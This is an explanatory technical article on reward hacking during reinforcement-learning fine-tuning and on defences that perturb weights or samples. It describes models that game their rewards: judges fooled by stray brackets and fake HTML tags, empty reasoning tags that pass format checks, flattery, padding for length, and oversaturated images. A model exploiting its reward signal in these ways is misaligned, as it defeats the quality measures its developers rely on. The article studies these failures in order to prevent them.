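# Perturbing weights or samples to reduce reward hacking in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

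## Reward hacking in fine-tuning and the places where noise can be added

Developers usually train language models and image generators in stages. Pretraining fits the model to a large body of text or pictures. Fine-tuning then adjusts it so that its outputs score higher on some measure of quality. This is a form of reinforcement learning when the training loop generates outputs, scores them and changes the weights accordingly. Reward hacking is a common failure in fine-tuning, where the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. One family of remedies deliberately makes small changes to the model's weights or generated samples during training, so that a gain in score counts only if it remains after the change.

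### Policy, proxy reward and true reward

The policy is the model being fine-tuned. It has weights $\theta$ and, given a prompt $c$, produces an output $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(x \mid c)$. The true reward $r^*(x,c)$ is the quality the designers want. Nobody can measure it for every sample in a training run, so training maximises a proxy reward $r(x,c)$ instead.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish three sorts of proxy. A rule-based reward checks the output mechanically, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one, and often adds a term for correct formatting. A language-model judge is a second model with instructions to grade the output. A reward model is a network that learns from pairs of outputs which of the two people prefer, usually on the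 assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that

$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_0) = \sigma\big(r^*(x_1,c) - r^*(x_0,c)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only differences in reward matter here, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

Definitions of reward hacking vary in strictness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the near-synonym "over-optimisation" only when more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Looser definitions of both terms also include a milder effect seen in many experiments, where proxy reward rises but true quality does not change.

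Image generators give the most visible examples. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards, including HPS, a network that predicts which pictures people will like. Under HPS, the reward and the aesthetic scores rose, but the colours became oversaturated and the pictures matched their prompts less well. The metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The model also produced other defects under every reward they used, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, they assembled pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one clean and one with such a defect, and scored both. HPS ranked the clean picture higher in 108 of 202 pairs, barely better than chance, so training a policy to maximise HPS does little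 to discourage these defects.

In text, the equivalent is often strange formatting. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a somewhat larger model as judge. The judge was told to grade correctness from 1 to 5 and could see the correct answer, but the small model still learned to exploit it. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell, and the outputs filled with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists similar symptoms of over-optimised text, such as repetition, sudden switches of language and too many special characters.

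Rule-based rewards can fail in the same way. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that had to write its observations between "think" tags before answering. Some outputs left the tags empty, and the format check accepted them. The researchers then added a reward for length, after which some outputs contained extra pairs of tags that earned the reward without adding any reasoning.

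### The over-optimisation curve

It is hard to measure how far a score can rise before quality suffers using human judgements, because a study would need new ones at every stage of every run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth, a method that later work still uses. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons between outputs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, fine-tuned policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score during training.

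The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, levelled off and fell. As the horizontal axis they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where it started, and more exactly its square root $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

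with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy travel further before quality turns down. In their fits $\alpha$ could stay the same for proxies of every size, and the size of the proxy acted through $\beta$. A larger policy did not over-optimise more: at 1.2 and 6 billion parameters the gold score peaked after almost the same KL divergence.

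These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, and the coefficients are out of date, but the inverted-U shape has held up better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites the same shape in methods that train directly on preference pairs and have no separate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues used the gold-model design in their summarisation experiments, with a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model as gold. The design's weakness is that the gold model is also a neural network, so an exploit that raises both the proxy and gold scores will look like real improvement.

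### The KL penalty and what it costs

The usual remedy charges the policy for moving. A frozen copy of an earlier model serves as the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

In practice, the trainer estimates the divergence by averaging $\log \pi_\theta(x \mid c) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)$ over outputs sampled from the policy. The penalty is large where the policy often produces outputs that the reference would almost never produce, such as those with excess brackets. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in training from human feedback as of 2026.

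He also derives the policy that maximises the penalised objective:

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\lambda},$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. One consequence is that the penalty cannot tell a real gain from a false one. Suppose an exploit scores $\Delta$ higher than an honest answer. Its odds against that answer grow by a factor $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, just as they would if it really were better by $\Delta$. Raising $\lambda$ suppresses the exploit and holds back genuine improvement by the same factor.

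Gao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Whatever the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Ackermann and colleagues argue for an alternative to the penalty partly because keeping a policy near its starting point limits how much it can learn.

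Some pipelines for training models to reason at length have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting distribution anyway. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that the penalty came into use with learned reward models, which are trained on data from a reference policy, and that checkable answers remove that dependence. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation used by the reference model. According to Ackermann and colleagues, GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped it, while Kimi kept it for stability.

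About as many reports favour keeping the penalty. *APO* (2025) compared runs with and without it on a visual reasoning benchmark. The unpenalised model learned faster and led at most steps, but then began to decline while the penalised model kept improving. The unpenalised model also did worse on general benchmarks throughout. In the spatial-reasoning work with the extra tags, training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for long runs but finds that it can come to dominate the objective and shrink the updates, so the researchers periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

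Omitting the penalty seems most defensible where a program can check the answer. When the reward comes from a learned reward model or a judge, something else has to replace the penalty, and perturbation methods could fill that role.

### How a reward reaches the weights

Which perturbations are practical depends on how the training signal travels from the score back to the weights. There are two routes.

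Reward backpropagation is the direct one, and image generators are where it is common. A diffusion model starts from random noise $x_T$ and removes the noise in steps until an image $x_0$ remains. Each step is a differentiable function of the weights, and so is the reward model, which means that the whole chain from weights to score has a gradient. Training climbs it:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[r(x_0(x_T, c; \theta),\, c)\big].$$

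*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, a method of this kind that backpropagates through the full sampling procedure, and variants that save computation by backpropagating through only part of it. A survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), reports that the approach reaches high rewards faster than methods that use only the score. But the gradient of $r$ with respect to the image gives the pixel change that raises the score fastest, whether or not a person would see any improvement. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare the result to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image flips a classifier's output.

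Policy gradient methods treat the reward as a bare number. The trainer samples outputs, scores them, and raises the probability of those that beat a baseline $b(c)$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,c) - b(c))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid c)\big].$$

This works for text, where an output is a string of discrete tokens and no gradient passes through the sampling, and for rules and judges that are not differentiable at all. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the variant that matters most here, samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and takes the group's average score as the baseline. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, so that output $i$ receives the advantage

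$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes information about how far apart the scores are. Four images with scores of 0.281, 0.283, 0.285 and 0.287 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and they would get the same advantages if the gaps between the scores were a hundred times as large. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for much of the hacking in image generators, because it lets small errors in the reward model produce updates as large as real differences in quality would. Dr.GRPO, the version that Ackermann and colleagues use, subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

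*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) explains that modern image generators normally sample deterministically once the starting noise is fixed. GRPO needs varied outputs to compare, so Flow-GRPO adds fresh randomness at each sampling step. This noise is for exploration, and the reward model still scores the finished image as it is, so an image that exploits the reward model still receives the full reward.

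### Where to perturb, and how

In a perturbation defence, the trainer slightly shifts the weights or samples and credits the policy with the reward after the shift. The trainer hopes that exploits sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, so that a small shift removes most of their reward.

Three outcomes determine whether the defence works: the proxy reward, true quality and stability. The proxy reward shows how much optimisation still takes place under the defence, but a high value alone proves nothing. True quality needs a measure that was not used in training, such as human raters, a gold reward model or accuracy on checkable problems. Other automatic scores are weaker evidence. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator FLUX.1-dev on a version of HPS, the images became oversaturated and a prompt-following benchmark fell from 61.30 to 58.77, yet three quality scores not used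 in training rose slightly. Stability covers whether a run keeps improving or collapses, and how much that depends on training length and settings.

The trainer can shift the sample, the weights or both. A shift to the sample, $\delta$, alters the finished image before the reward model scores it. A shift to the weights, $\epsilon$, alters the policy, which then generates a different output $x_{\theta+\epsilon}$. The trainer can average over random noise or use the worst case, which is the shift that lowers the reward most within a perturbation radius $\rho$. Kim and Sim use the worst case for samples, for weights and for both together. For efficiency, they chose this over averaging over random noise. The gradient regularisation of Ackermann and colleagues is closely related to the worst case for weights. It penalises the squared norm of the training gradient, which they estimate by comparing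 the gradient at the current weights with the gradient at slightly shifted ones.

| What the trainer shifts | Average over random noise | Worst case within radius $\rho$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples | $\mathbb{E}_\delta\,[r(x_\theta + \delta)]$, random smoothing | $\min_\delta r(x_\theta + \delta)$, an adversarial shift of the image |
| Weights | $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,[r(x_{\theta+\epsilon})]$, as in evolution strategies, which score many randomly shifted copies of the weights | $\min_\epsilon r(x_{\theta+\epsilon})$, as in sharpness-aware minimisation, with gradient regularisation as a relative |
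| Both | $\mathbb{E}_{\delta,\epsilon}\,[r(x_{\theta+\epsilon} + \delta)]$ | $\min_{\delta,\epsilon} r(x_{\theta+\epsilon} + \delta)$, approximated by one step for each shift |

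## Why smoothing a reward could remove some exploits and leave others

Perturbation defences rest on the guess that exploits sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, while genuine quality varies more gradually. A good photograph with slightly altered pixels is still a good photograph, so it should keep most of its reward. An exploit that covers a wide region would also keep its reward, so the defence would not remove it.

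### Exploits as adversarial examples

The guess comes from research on adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that attackers use to fool classifiers. Kim and Sim, who compare reward hacking to such an attack, hypothesise that a reward model predicts human preferences best where its score changes slowly with the image, and that steep regions are where it goes wrong. They define the sharpness of the reward at an image $x$ as the largest fall in reward within a small distance $\rho$ (leaving out the prompt $c$ for brevity):

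$$S(x) = r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta).$$

In one of their training runs, sharpness was higher when other measures of image quality were lower.

Earlier work on classifiers gives the analogy some support. Some image generators use a classifier's gradient to steer sampling. Kim and Sim cite evidence that ordinary classifiers make the images worse, and that training the classifiers on adversarial examples reduces the problem. They consider it impractical to train reward models this way because it needs a more expressive model and a lot of labelled data.

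Randomised smoothing avoids retraining. The user adds different Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs a fixed classifier on each copy and takes the most common answer. That answer is mathematically guaranteed to stay the same under any perturbation below a certain size. Kim and Sim took the idea of making a frozen model more robust from randomised smoothing.

Ackermann and colleagues make a similar argument for language models. A judge may give a high score to a wrong answer with particular formatting, but low scores to ordinarily formatted answers with nearly the same meaning. If distance is measured by difference in meaning, the high score would be a narrow peak in the reward.

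An attacker on a classifier stays close to a real photograph, so the correct label cannot have changed. The analogy with reward hacking is weaker here because training can move a policy any distance from its starting point. Research on adversarial examples shows that narrow errors are common near ordinary inputs, but it gives no reason to think that all of a reward model's errors are narrow.

### What the two kinds of smoothing subtract

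For a shift to the sample, the worst-case reward and the random-smoothing average, here over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, are

$$r_{\min}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x+\delta), \qquad r_{\mathrm{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[r(x+\delta)\big].$$

For small shifts, a Taylor expansion shows what each one does to the reward:

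$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + \delta^\top \nabla r(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

Here $\nabla r$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the surface curves. The worst shift on a slope points straight downhill and uses the whole radius, so

$$r_{\min}(x) \approx r(x) - \rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|.$$

For the average, the gradient term vanishes because the noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill. In the curvature term, the product $\delta_i\delta_j$ averages to $\sigma^2$ when $i=j$ and to zero otherwise. This leaves only the diagonal of the Hessian, whose sum is the trace:

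$$r_{\mathrm{avg}}(x) \approx r(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

At a peak the gradient is zero, so curvature determines both the average and the worst case. The surface bends downwards in every direction that matters, which makes the trace negative and lowers the average. The worst shift is now along the direction of sharpest curvature. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, derive the equivalent results for a training loss, where lower is better, so the signs are reversed.

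| Position on the reward surface | Worst case within radius $\rho$ | Average over Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On a slope | Subtracts $\rho$ times the steepness | Subtracts nothing if the slope is straight |
| At a peak | Subtracts $\rho^2/2$ times the sharpest curvature | Subtracts $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of all curvatures |

The difference between averaging and taking the worst case becomes very large in high dimensions. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Suppose that an exploit's peak curves equally sharply in 100 directions and is flat in all the others. Random noise with the same typical length as the worst-case shift is spread over all 786,432 directions, so very little of it falls in the 100 curved ones. Averaging over the noise then lowers the peak's reward by only about 1/7,900 as much as taking the worst case does. A trainer could use stronger noise,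 but that would also do more damage to good images.

In practice the trainer approximates the worst shift with a single step down the gradient. This works well on a slope, but at a peak there is no gradient to follow. Wen and colleagues prove that near an optimum, minimising this one-step measure can favour different solutions from minimising the true worst case. Minimising the true worst case picks the optimum whose largest curvature is lowest, whereas minimising the one-step measure picks the one whose smallest non-zero curvature is lowest.

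### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that every possible output is a point on a line, and that the proxy reward has three bumps, far enough apart not to affect each other:

$$r(x) = e^{-x^2/2} + 2\,e^{-(x-10)^2/(2 \cdot 0.05^2)} + 2\,e^{-(x-20)^2/2}.$$

The bump at 0 is genuine quality, with height 1 and width 1. The bump at 10 is a narrow exploit with height 2 and width 0.05, and the bump at 20 is a broad exploit with height 2 and width 1. Both smoothed values have exact formulas at the top of a bump with height $h$ and width $w$:

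$$r_{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad r_{\min} = h\,e^{-\rho^2/(2w^2)}.$$

| Bump | Original peak | Average, $\sigma = 0.2$ | Worst case, $\rho = 0.2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine hill | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Narrow exploit | 2 | 0.49 | 0.0007 |
| Broad exploit | 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

Before smoothing, each exploit has twice the reward of the genuine hill. Smoothing lowers the narrow exploit's reward below that of the genuine hill. The broad exploit's reward remains twice that of the genuine hill for any choice of $\sigma$ or $\rho$, because the two have the same width and smoothing shrinks their rewards by the same factor.

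The narrow exploit drops below the genuine hill once $\rho$ passes about 0.06 or $\sigma$ passes about 0.09, which is slightly more than the exploit's width. At that size, the Taylor expansions no longer apply to the exploit. For example, with $\sigma = 0.2$, the expansion for the average gives −14 at the narrow peak, but the correct value is 0.49. The expansions show what a very small perturbation penalises, but removing a spike altogether requires a larger perturbation.

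Exploits of intermediate width are harder to remove. For example, averaging never brings an exploit with height 2 and width 0.8 below the genuine hill, however strong the noise. Using the worst case does so only when $\rho$ reaches about 1.6, and by then the genuine hill has lost about 70% of its reward. Smoothing can remove exploits while preserving most of the genuine reward only when the exploits are much narrower than real improvements.

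A one-dimensional example also makes narrow exploits look easier to avoid than they are. A policy following the reward uphill along a line would rarely come across a spike 0.05 wide. But an image can be changed in hundreds of thousands of directions, and adversarial examples suggest that a small change in at least one of them usually produces a large false gain.

### From flat weights to an accurate proxy

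Ackermann and colleagues try to prove a link between flatness and the accuracy of the proxy. Ideally, they would like training to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty for the proxy's errors on the policy's current outputs:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,c)] - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}.$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is high when the proxy assigns a low probability to the preferences people express. Nobody can compute this loss during ordinary training because it requires new comparisons every time the policy changes. They instead penalise $\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$, where $J(\theta)$ is the expected proxy reward. They justify the replacement in three steps.

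**A small gradient favours flat weights.** The mean value theorem bounds the difference in $J$ between two settings of the weights by the distance between them times the gradient norm at some point in between. If the gradient is small throughout a neighbourhood, the reward cannot fall quickly there. A small gradient at a single point does not guarantee this, because the gradient is zero at the top of every smooth peak, however narrow, so the penalty can discourage only the steep slopes around a narrow peak.

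**Flat weights make outputs robust.** Call a maximum flat if no weight shift of length $\rho$ or less lowers the expected reward by more than $\ell$. Ackermann and colleagues assume that each output is a vector $x = \mu_\theta(c) + Z$, where $\mu_\theta(c)$ is the policy's mean output for the prompt and $Z$ is Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance. Small changes to the weights then move the mean output. They also assume that the proxy is $M$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance between outputs. Under these assumptions, Proposition 3.3 limits the slope of the proxy at the mean output to

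$$G = \frac{\ell}{D} + \frac{M D}{2} + M\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|,$$

where $D$ is the size of the output shifts that the weight shifts cover. This part adapts a result that Lee and Yoon proved for control tasks.

The proposition then turns to "sharp pairs". These are two outputs for the same prompt that lie within a distance $\tau$ of each other, but whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. If $K/\tau$ is greater than $G$, then

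$$P(\text{sharp pair}) \le 2\,P\big(\|Z\| > R\big), \qquad R = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{K}{\tau} - G\right).$$

The proxy is not steep enough within a distance $R$ of the mean output to produce such a pair, so at least one of the two outputs must lie further out, where the policy may rarely sample. A flatter maximum has a smaller $\ell$, which lowers $G$, enlarges $R$ and tightens the limit on sharp pairs.

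**Sharp pairs mean that the proxy is wrong.** For this step the true reward must be Lipschitz, which means that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Two outputs within $\tau$ of each other then differ in true reward by at most $L\tau$, so people should be close to indifferent between them. The proxy predicts a strong preference for one of them. Proposition 3.4 converts this disagreement into a minimum error. For $K > L\tau$,

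$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r^*) \ge 2\big(\mathrm{logistic}(K) - \mathrm{logistic}(L\tau)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair}).$$

For example, let $L\tau = 0.1$ and $K = 2$. People would prefer the better output at most 52.5% of the time, but the proxy would predict at least 88%. If one pair in ten is sharp, the proxy's loss is at least 0.025 higher than the true reward's loss. A proxy that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so the difference is small but not negligible.

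Proposition 3.4 gives a lower limit on the proxy's error. Flat weights reduce that limit, but the actual error can still be much higher. The two propositions therefore show that flatness removes one cause of inaccuracy, but not that the proxy is accurate at a flat maximum.

The Bradley–Terry loss is also a limited measure of hacking, because it compares only outputs from the current policy. Suppose a reward model gives every flattering answer three points too many. Once the policy flatters the user in every answer, both outputs in every pair get the same three extra points, and the error cancels. The reward model could then rank the policy's outputs accurately even though the policy had already hacked it.

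### How well the assumptions fit real models

The Gaussian policy resembles an image generator, whose outputs are continuous, more than it resembles a language model, which picks tokens from a list. The proof also assumes a fixed amount of noise, whereas a language model can become more or less certain during training. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers continuous outputs, and they rely on experiments to support the method for language models. In those experiments, the gradient norm and the reward model's error tended to fall together.

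A further assumption, stated in the appendix, is that changes to the weights can move the mean output in any direction. But some directions may respond only weakly, so a small weight shift tests only a tiny output shift in those directions. The proposition gives an upper limit for $D$ based on the most responsive direction, while the distance that flatness covers depends on the least responsive one. An exploit in that least responsive direction could therefore be sharp even if the weights look flat.

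The smoothness assumption nearly excludes the exploits the argument is about. In the one-dimensional example, the narrow exploit requires $M$ to be at least 800. If the policy's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the last term of $G$ alone is about 128, while the steepest slope anywhere on the three bumps is about 24, so the proposition rules out only slopes steeper than any that occur. It becomes informative when the policy's noise is much narrower than the exploit, or when the proxy is already fairly smooth.

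A Lipschitz true reward is plausible for images, since tiny pixel changes rarely affect how good a picture looks. But pixel distance is a poor guide to what people see. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that shifting an image sideways by one to four pixels can put it a large Euclidean distance from the original. A viewer would hardly notice the shift, but the shifted image would fall outside a small perturbation radius.

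For text, the choice of distance matters even more. If distance is the number of changed characters, "42" and "43" are close, even though one may be the right answer to a mathematics problem and the other wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in a space that captures meaning, such as the language model's internal representations. A wrong answer with strange brackets would then be close to the same answer without them, and a large difference between their scores would reveal an error by the judge. Ackermann and colleagues do not construct such a distance or show that small weight shifts correspond to small distances by that measure.

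### Tasks with one right answer

The Lipschitz assumption is hardest to defend for tasks with exact answers. Ackermann and colleagues accept that, in reasoning tasks, one could argue that the true reward should be non-zero only for a single correct answer in a specific format. In that case, two similar texts may rightly receive very different proxy rewards, and smoothing over texts would penalise the right answer along with the exploits.

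Perturbing the weights partly avoids this problem, because the probability of each text changes smoothly with the weights even if the reward jumps from one text to another. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the policy answers correctly with probability $p$. The expected reward is $p$, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of the correct answer is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 when $p = 0.6$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. A small weight shift therefore does little to lower the expected reward of a policy that reliably finds the answer.

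By the same calculation, the expected reward is just as flat for a policy that uses an exploit in 99% of its outputs. With GRPO the gradient can vanish, because when every output in a group has the same score, every advantage is zero. Penalising steep regions of the expected reward may make it harder for a policy to start using an exploit, but it would do little to a policy that already uses one consistently.

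### Sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled

An older problem with flatness in weight space is that it can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Dinh and colleagues showed this for networks with rectifier units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying all the weights into a rectifier by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 does not change the network's output, but it does change the gradient and the Hessian. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, there is another minimum with identical behaviour whose sharpest curvature is arbitrarily large.

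A reward equal to the product of two weights, $ab$, shows the effect on a gradient penalty. At $a = b = 1$, the squared gradient norm is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. At $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the reward is still 1, but the squared gradient norm is 100.01. An optimiser could cut the penalty by a factor of 50 by rebalancing the weights, without changing the policy's outputs.

Perturbing samples instead of weights has the same problem. Dinh and colleagues make the same objection to gradients with respect to a network's inputs, because standardising or otherwise rescaling the data changes them. An exploit that is narrow in raw pixels may be broad in another representation of the same image.

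Fine-tuning is unlikely to rescale the weights to an extreme degree, since every run starts from the same pretrained weights and usually changes them only a little. Comparing sharpness at two points in one run therefore makes more sense than comparing it between different models. But the pretrained weights' scaling is still arbitrary, and it determines which weight shifts count as small.

Other researchers tried to fix the measure with "adaptive" sharpness, which does not change when the weights are rescaled. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several versions on networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned ones, mostly transformers. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation (performance on new data) and correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper solutions did better on data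 unlike the training data.

*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) reports a similar result for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Among versions fine-tuned on a standard image-recognition dataset, flatter ones consistently did worse on unfamiliar data, although measuring sharpness layer by layer was more informative. The paper also notes that the usual belief in flat solutions rests mainly on studies of older types of network and small datasets. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found both sharp and flat models that generalised perfectly in simple artificial tasks, though it still describes the basis for favouring flatness in general as strong.

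These results weaken any general claim that flat solutions are better, but they are only indirect evidence about reward hacking because they measure whether a network performs well on new data under the same objective. Ackermann and colleagues distinguish that question from their own, which is whether the proxy agrees with the true reward on the policy's outputs. A policy could earn the same proxy reward on new prompts as on training prompts while hacking the proxy on both.

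### Which exploits are likely to be broad

The broad bump in the one-dimensional example illustrates a limitation that Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. They do not show that gradient regularisation keeps a policy away from regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. They warn that if a proxy has such regions, the method could even cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm could be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments and do not know of any proxy with such regions.

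Several familiar exploits look like candidates. What follows is inference from how these exploits work, without measurements of their width.

A steady bias toward length is the clearest example of an exploit that smoothing leaves in place, because the reward has no peak to flatten. Suppose that a reward model adds a fixed bonus $b$ for every extra word, regardless of what the word contributes. If we treat length as continuous, averaging over random changes in length leaves the bonus per word unchanged. Taking the worst case over changes of up to $\rho$ words subtracts $\rho b$ from the reward, but it subtracts the same amount from short and long answers. Under both methods, another word still earns $b$, so the policy has the same incentive to write more.

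Flattery is probably a broad exploit as well. There are many ways to praise a user or agree with a mistaken opinion, and a reward model that gives one of them a high score will probably do the same for most of the others. A small change to the wording or the weights would usually produce another flattering answer. The oversaturated colours that Hong and colleagues saw under HPS may be similar, since an oversaturated picture stays oversaturated when its pixels change slightly.

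Format checks can create exploits where the reward is completely flat. In the spatial-reasoning work, the check accepted "think" tags with nothing between them. It would have given the same reward for empty tags, random words or careful reasoning, so small changes to the text between the tags would not have revealed the problem.

The best candidates for narrow exploits are faint pixel patterns and odd strings of symbols. The brackets and invented HTML tags that fooled the judge on GSM8K may also be narrow, since the gradient norm rose when that exploit appeared. But an exploit's width in text can differ from its width in weight space. A judge might accept hundreds of bracket patterns, which would make the exploit broad in text, while the policy might need precisely tuned weights to produce any of them, which would make it narrow in weight space.

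If a proxy has both narrow and broad exploits, smoothing could also change which one the policy learns. In the one-dimensional example, the two exploits start with equal rewards, but after averaging with $\sigma = 0.2$, the broad one's reward is four times the narrow one's. If a developer removed the strange symbols this way, the policy might then write longer or more flattering answers, and the developer would have to correct the reward model itself.

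## Perturbing the generated samples

Perturbing samples means changing each output, or the test it has to pass, before giving the reward, without changing the policy's weights. This approach suits images because each pixel's value can change slightly. Text can't be changed in such small steps, so language models need other kinds of perturbation.

### One training step on an image

Kim and Sim train the policy on the worst-case reward of each image instead of its ordinary reward:

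$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r\big(x_0(x_T,c;\theta)+\delta,\; c\big)\Big].$$

With the one-step approximation of the minimum, each round of training works as follows:

1. The policy generates an image $x_0$ from random noise and a prompt.
2. The reward model scores the image, and backpropagation gives the gradient $g = \nabla_{x_0} r$, which lists how much the score would change if each value in the image rose slightly.
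3. The trainer moves the image a distance $\rho$ against the gradient, so that $\delta = -\rho\, g/\|g\|$.
4. The reward model scores the moved image $x_0+\delta$, and the trainer sends the gradient of this second score back through the generator to the weights.

For an image with only two values and a reward gradient of $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, setting $\rho = 0.01$ gives a shift of $(-0.006, -0.008)$. To first order, the reward falls by $3 \times 0.006 + 4 \times 0.008 = 0.05$, which is $\rho$ times the length of the gradient.

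In the last step, the trainer treats the shift $\delta$ as a constant. The shift depends on the image, and so on the weights, but differentiating through that dependence would require second derivatives of the reward model. Kim and Sim state that they hold the shift constant when they perturb the weights. They don't repeat this for images, though their equations have the same form in both cases. Holding the shift constant introduces little error, because if $\delta$ were the exact minimiser, the gradient would be the same either way.

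They also do not specify whether the shift applies to the pixels or to the latent, the compressed version of the image that generators such as Stable Diffusion work on before decoding it. The steps are the same either way, but a small shift in the latent can change many pixels in a coordinated way, so the two versions would test different neighbours of the image.

Perturbing the samples changes only the policy's training signal. The reward model isn't updated, unlike a classifier in adversarial training, so it keeps all its errors.

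### Why the update changes direction

If the trainer simply subtracted 0.05 from every score, the policy would learn exactly what it learned before, because a constant has no gradient. The image-space step has more effect because it takes the gradient at a different place. The weights receive

$$\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla r(x_0+\delta), \qquad \nabla r(x_0+\delta) \approx g - \rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|},$$

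where $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives. Directions in which the reward curves strongly change the most.

Suppose that in the two-value image the first value leads towards a narrow exploit and the second towards a real improvement. The reward curves upwards at the foot of the exploit's spike, say with a second derivative of 400, and is linear in the other direction. The shift of −0.006 changes the first component of the gradient from 3 to $3 - 400 \times 0.006 = 0.6$, while the second stays at 4. The policy was moving almost equally towards both before the shift, and now moves mainly towards the real improvement.

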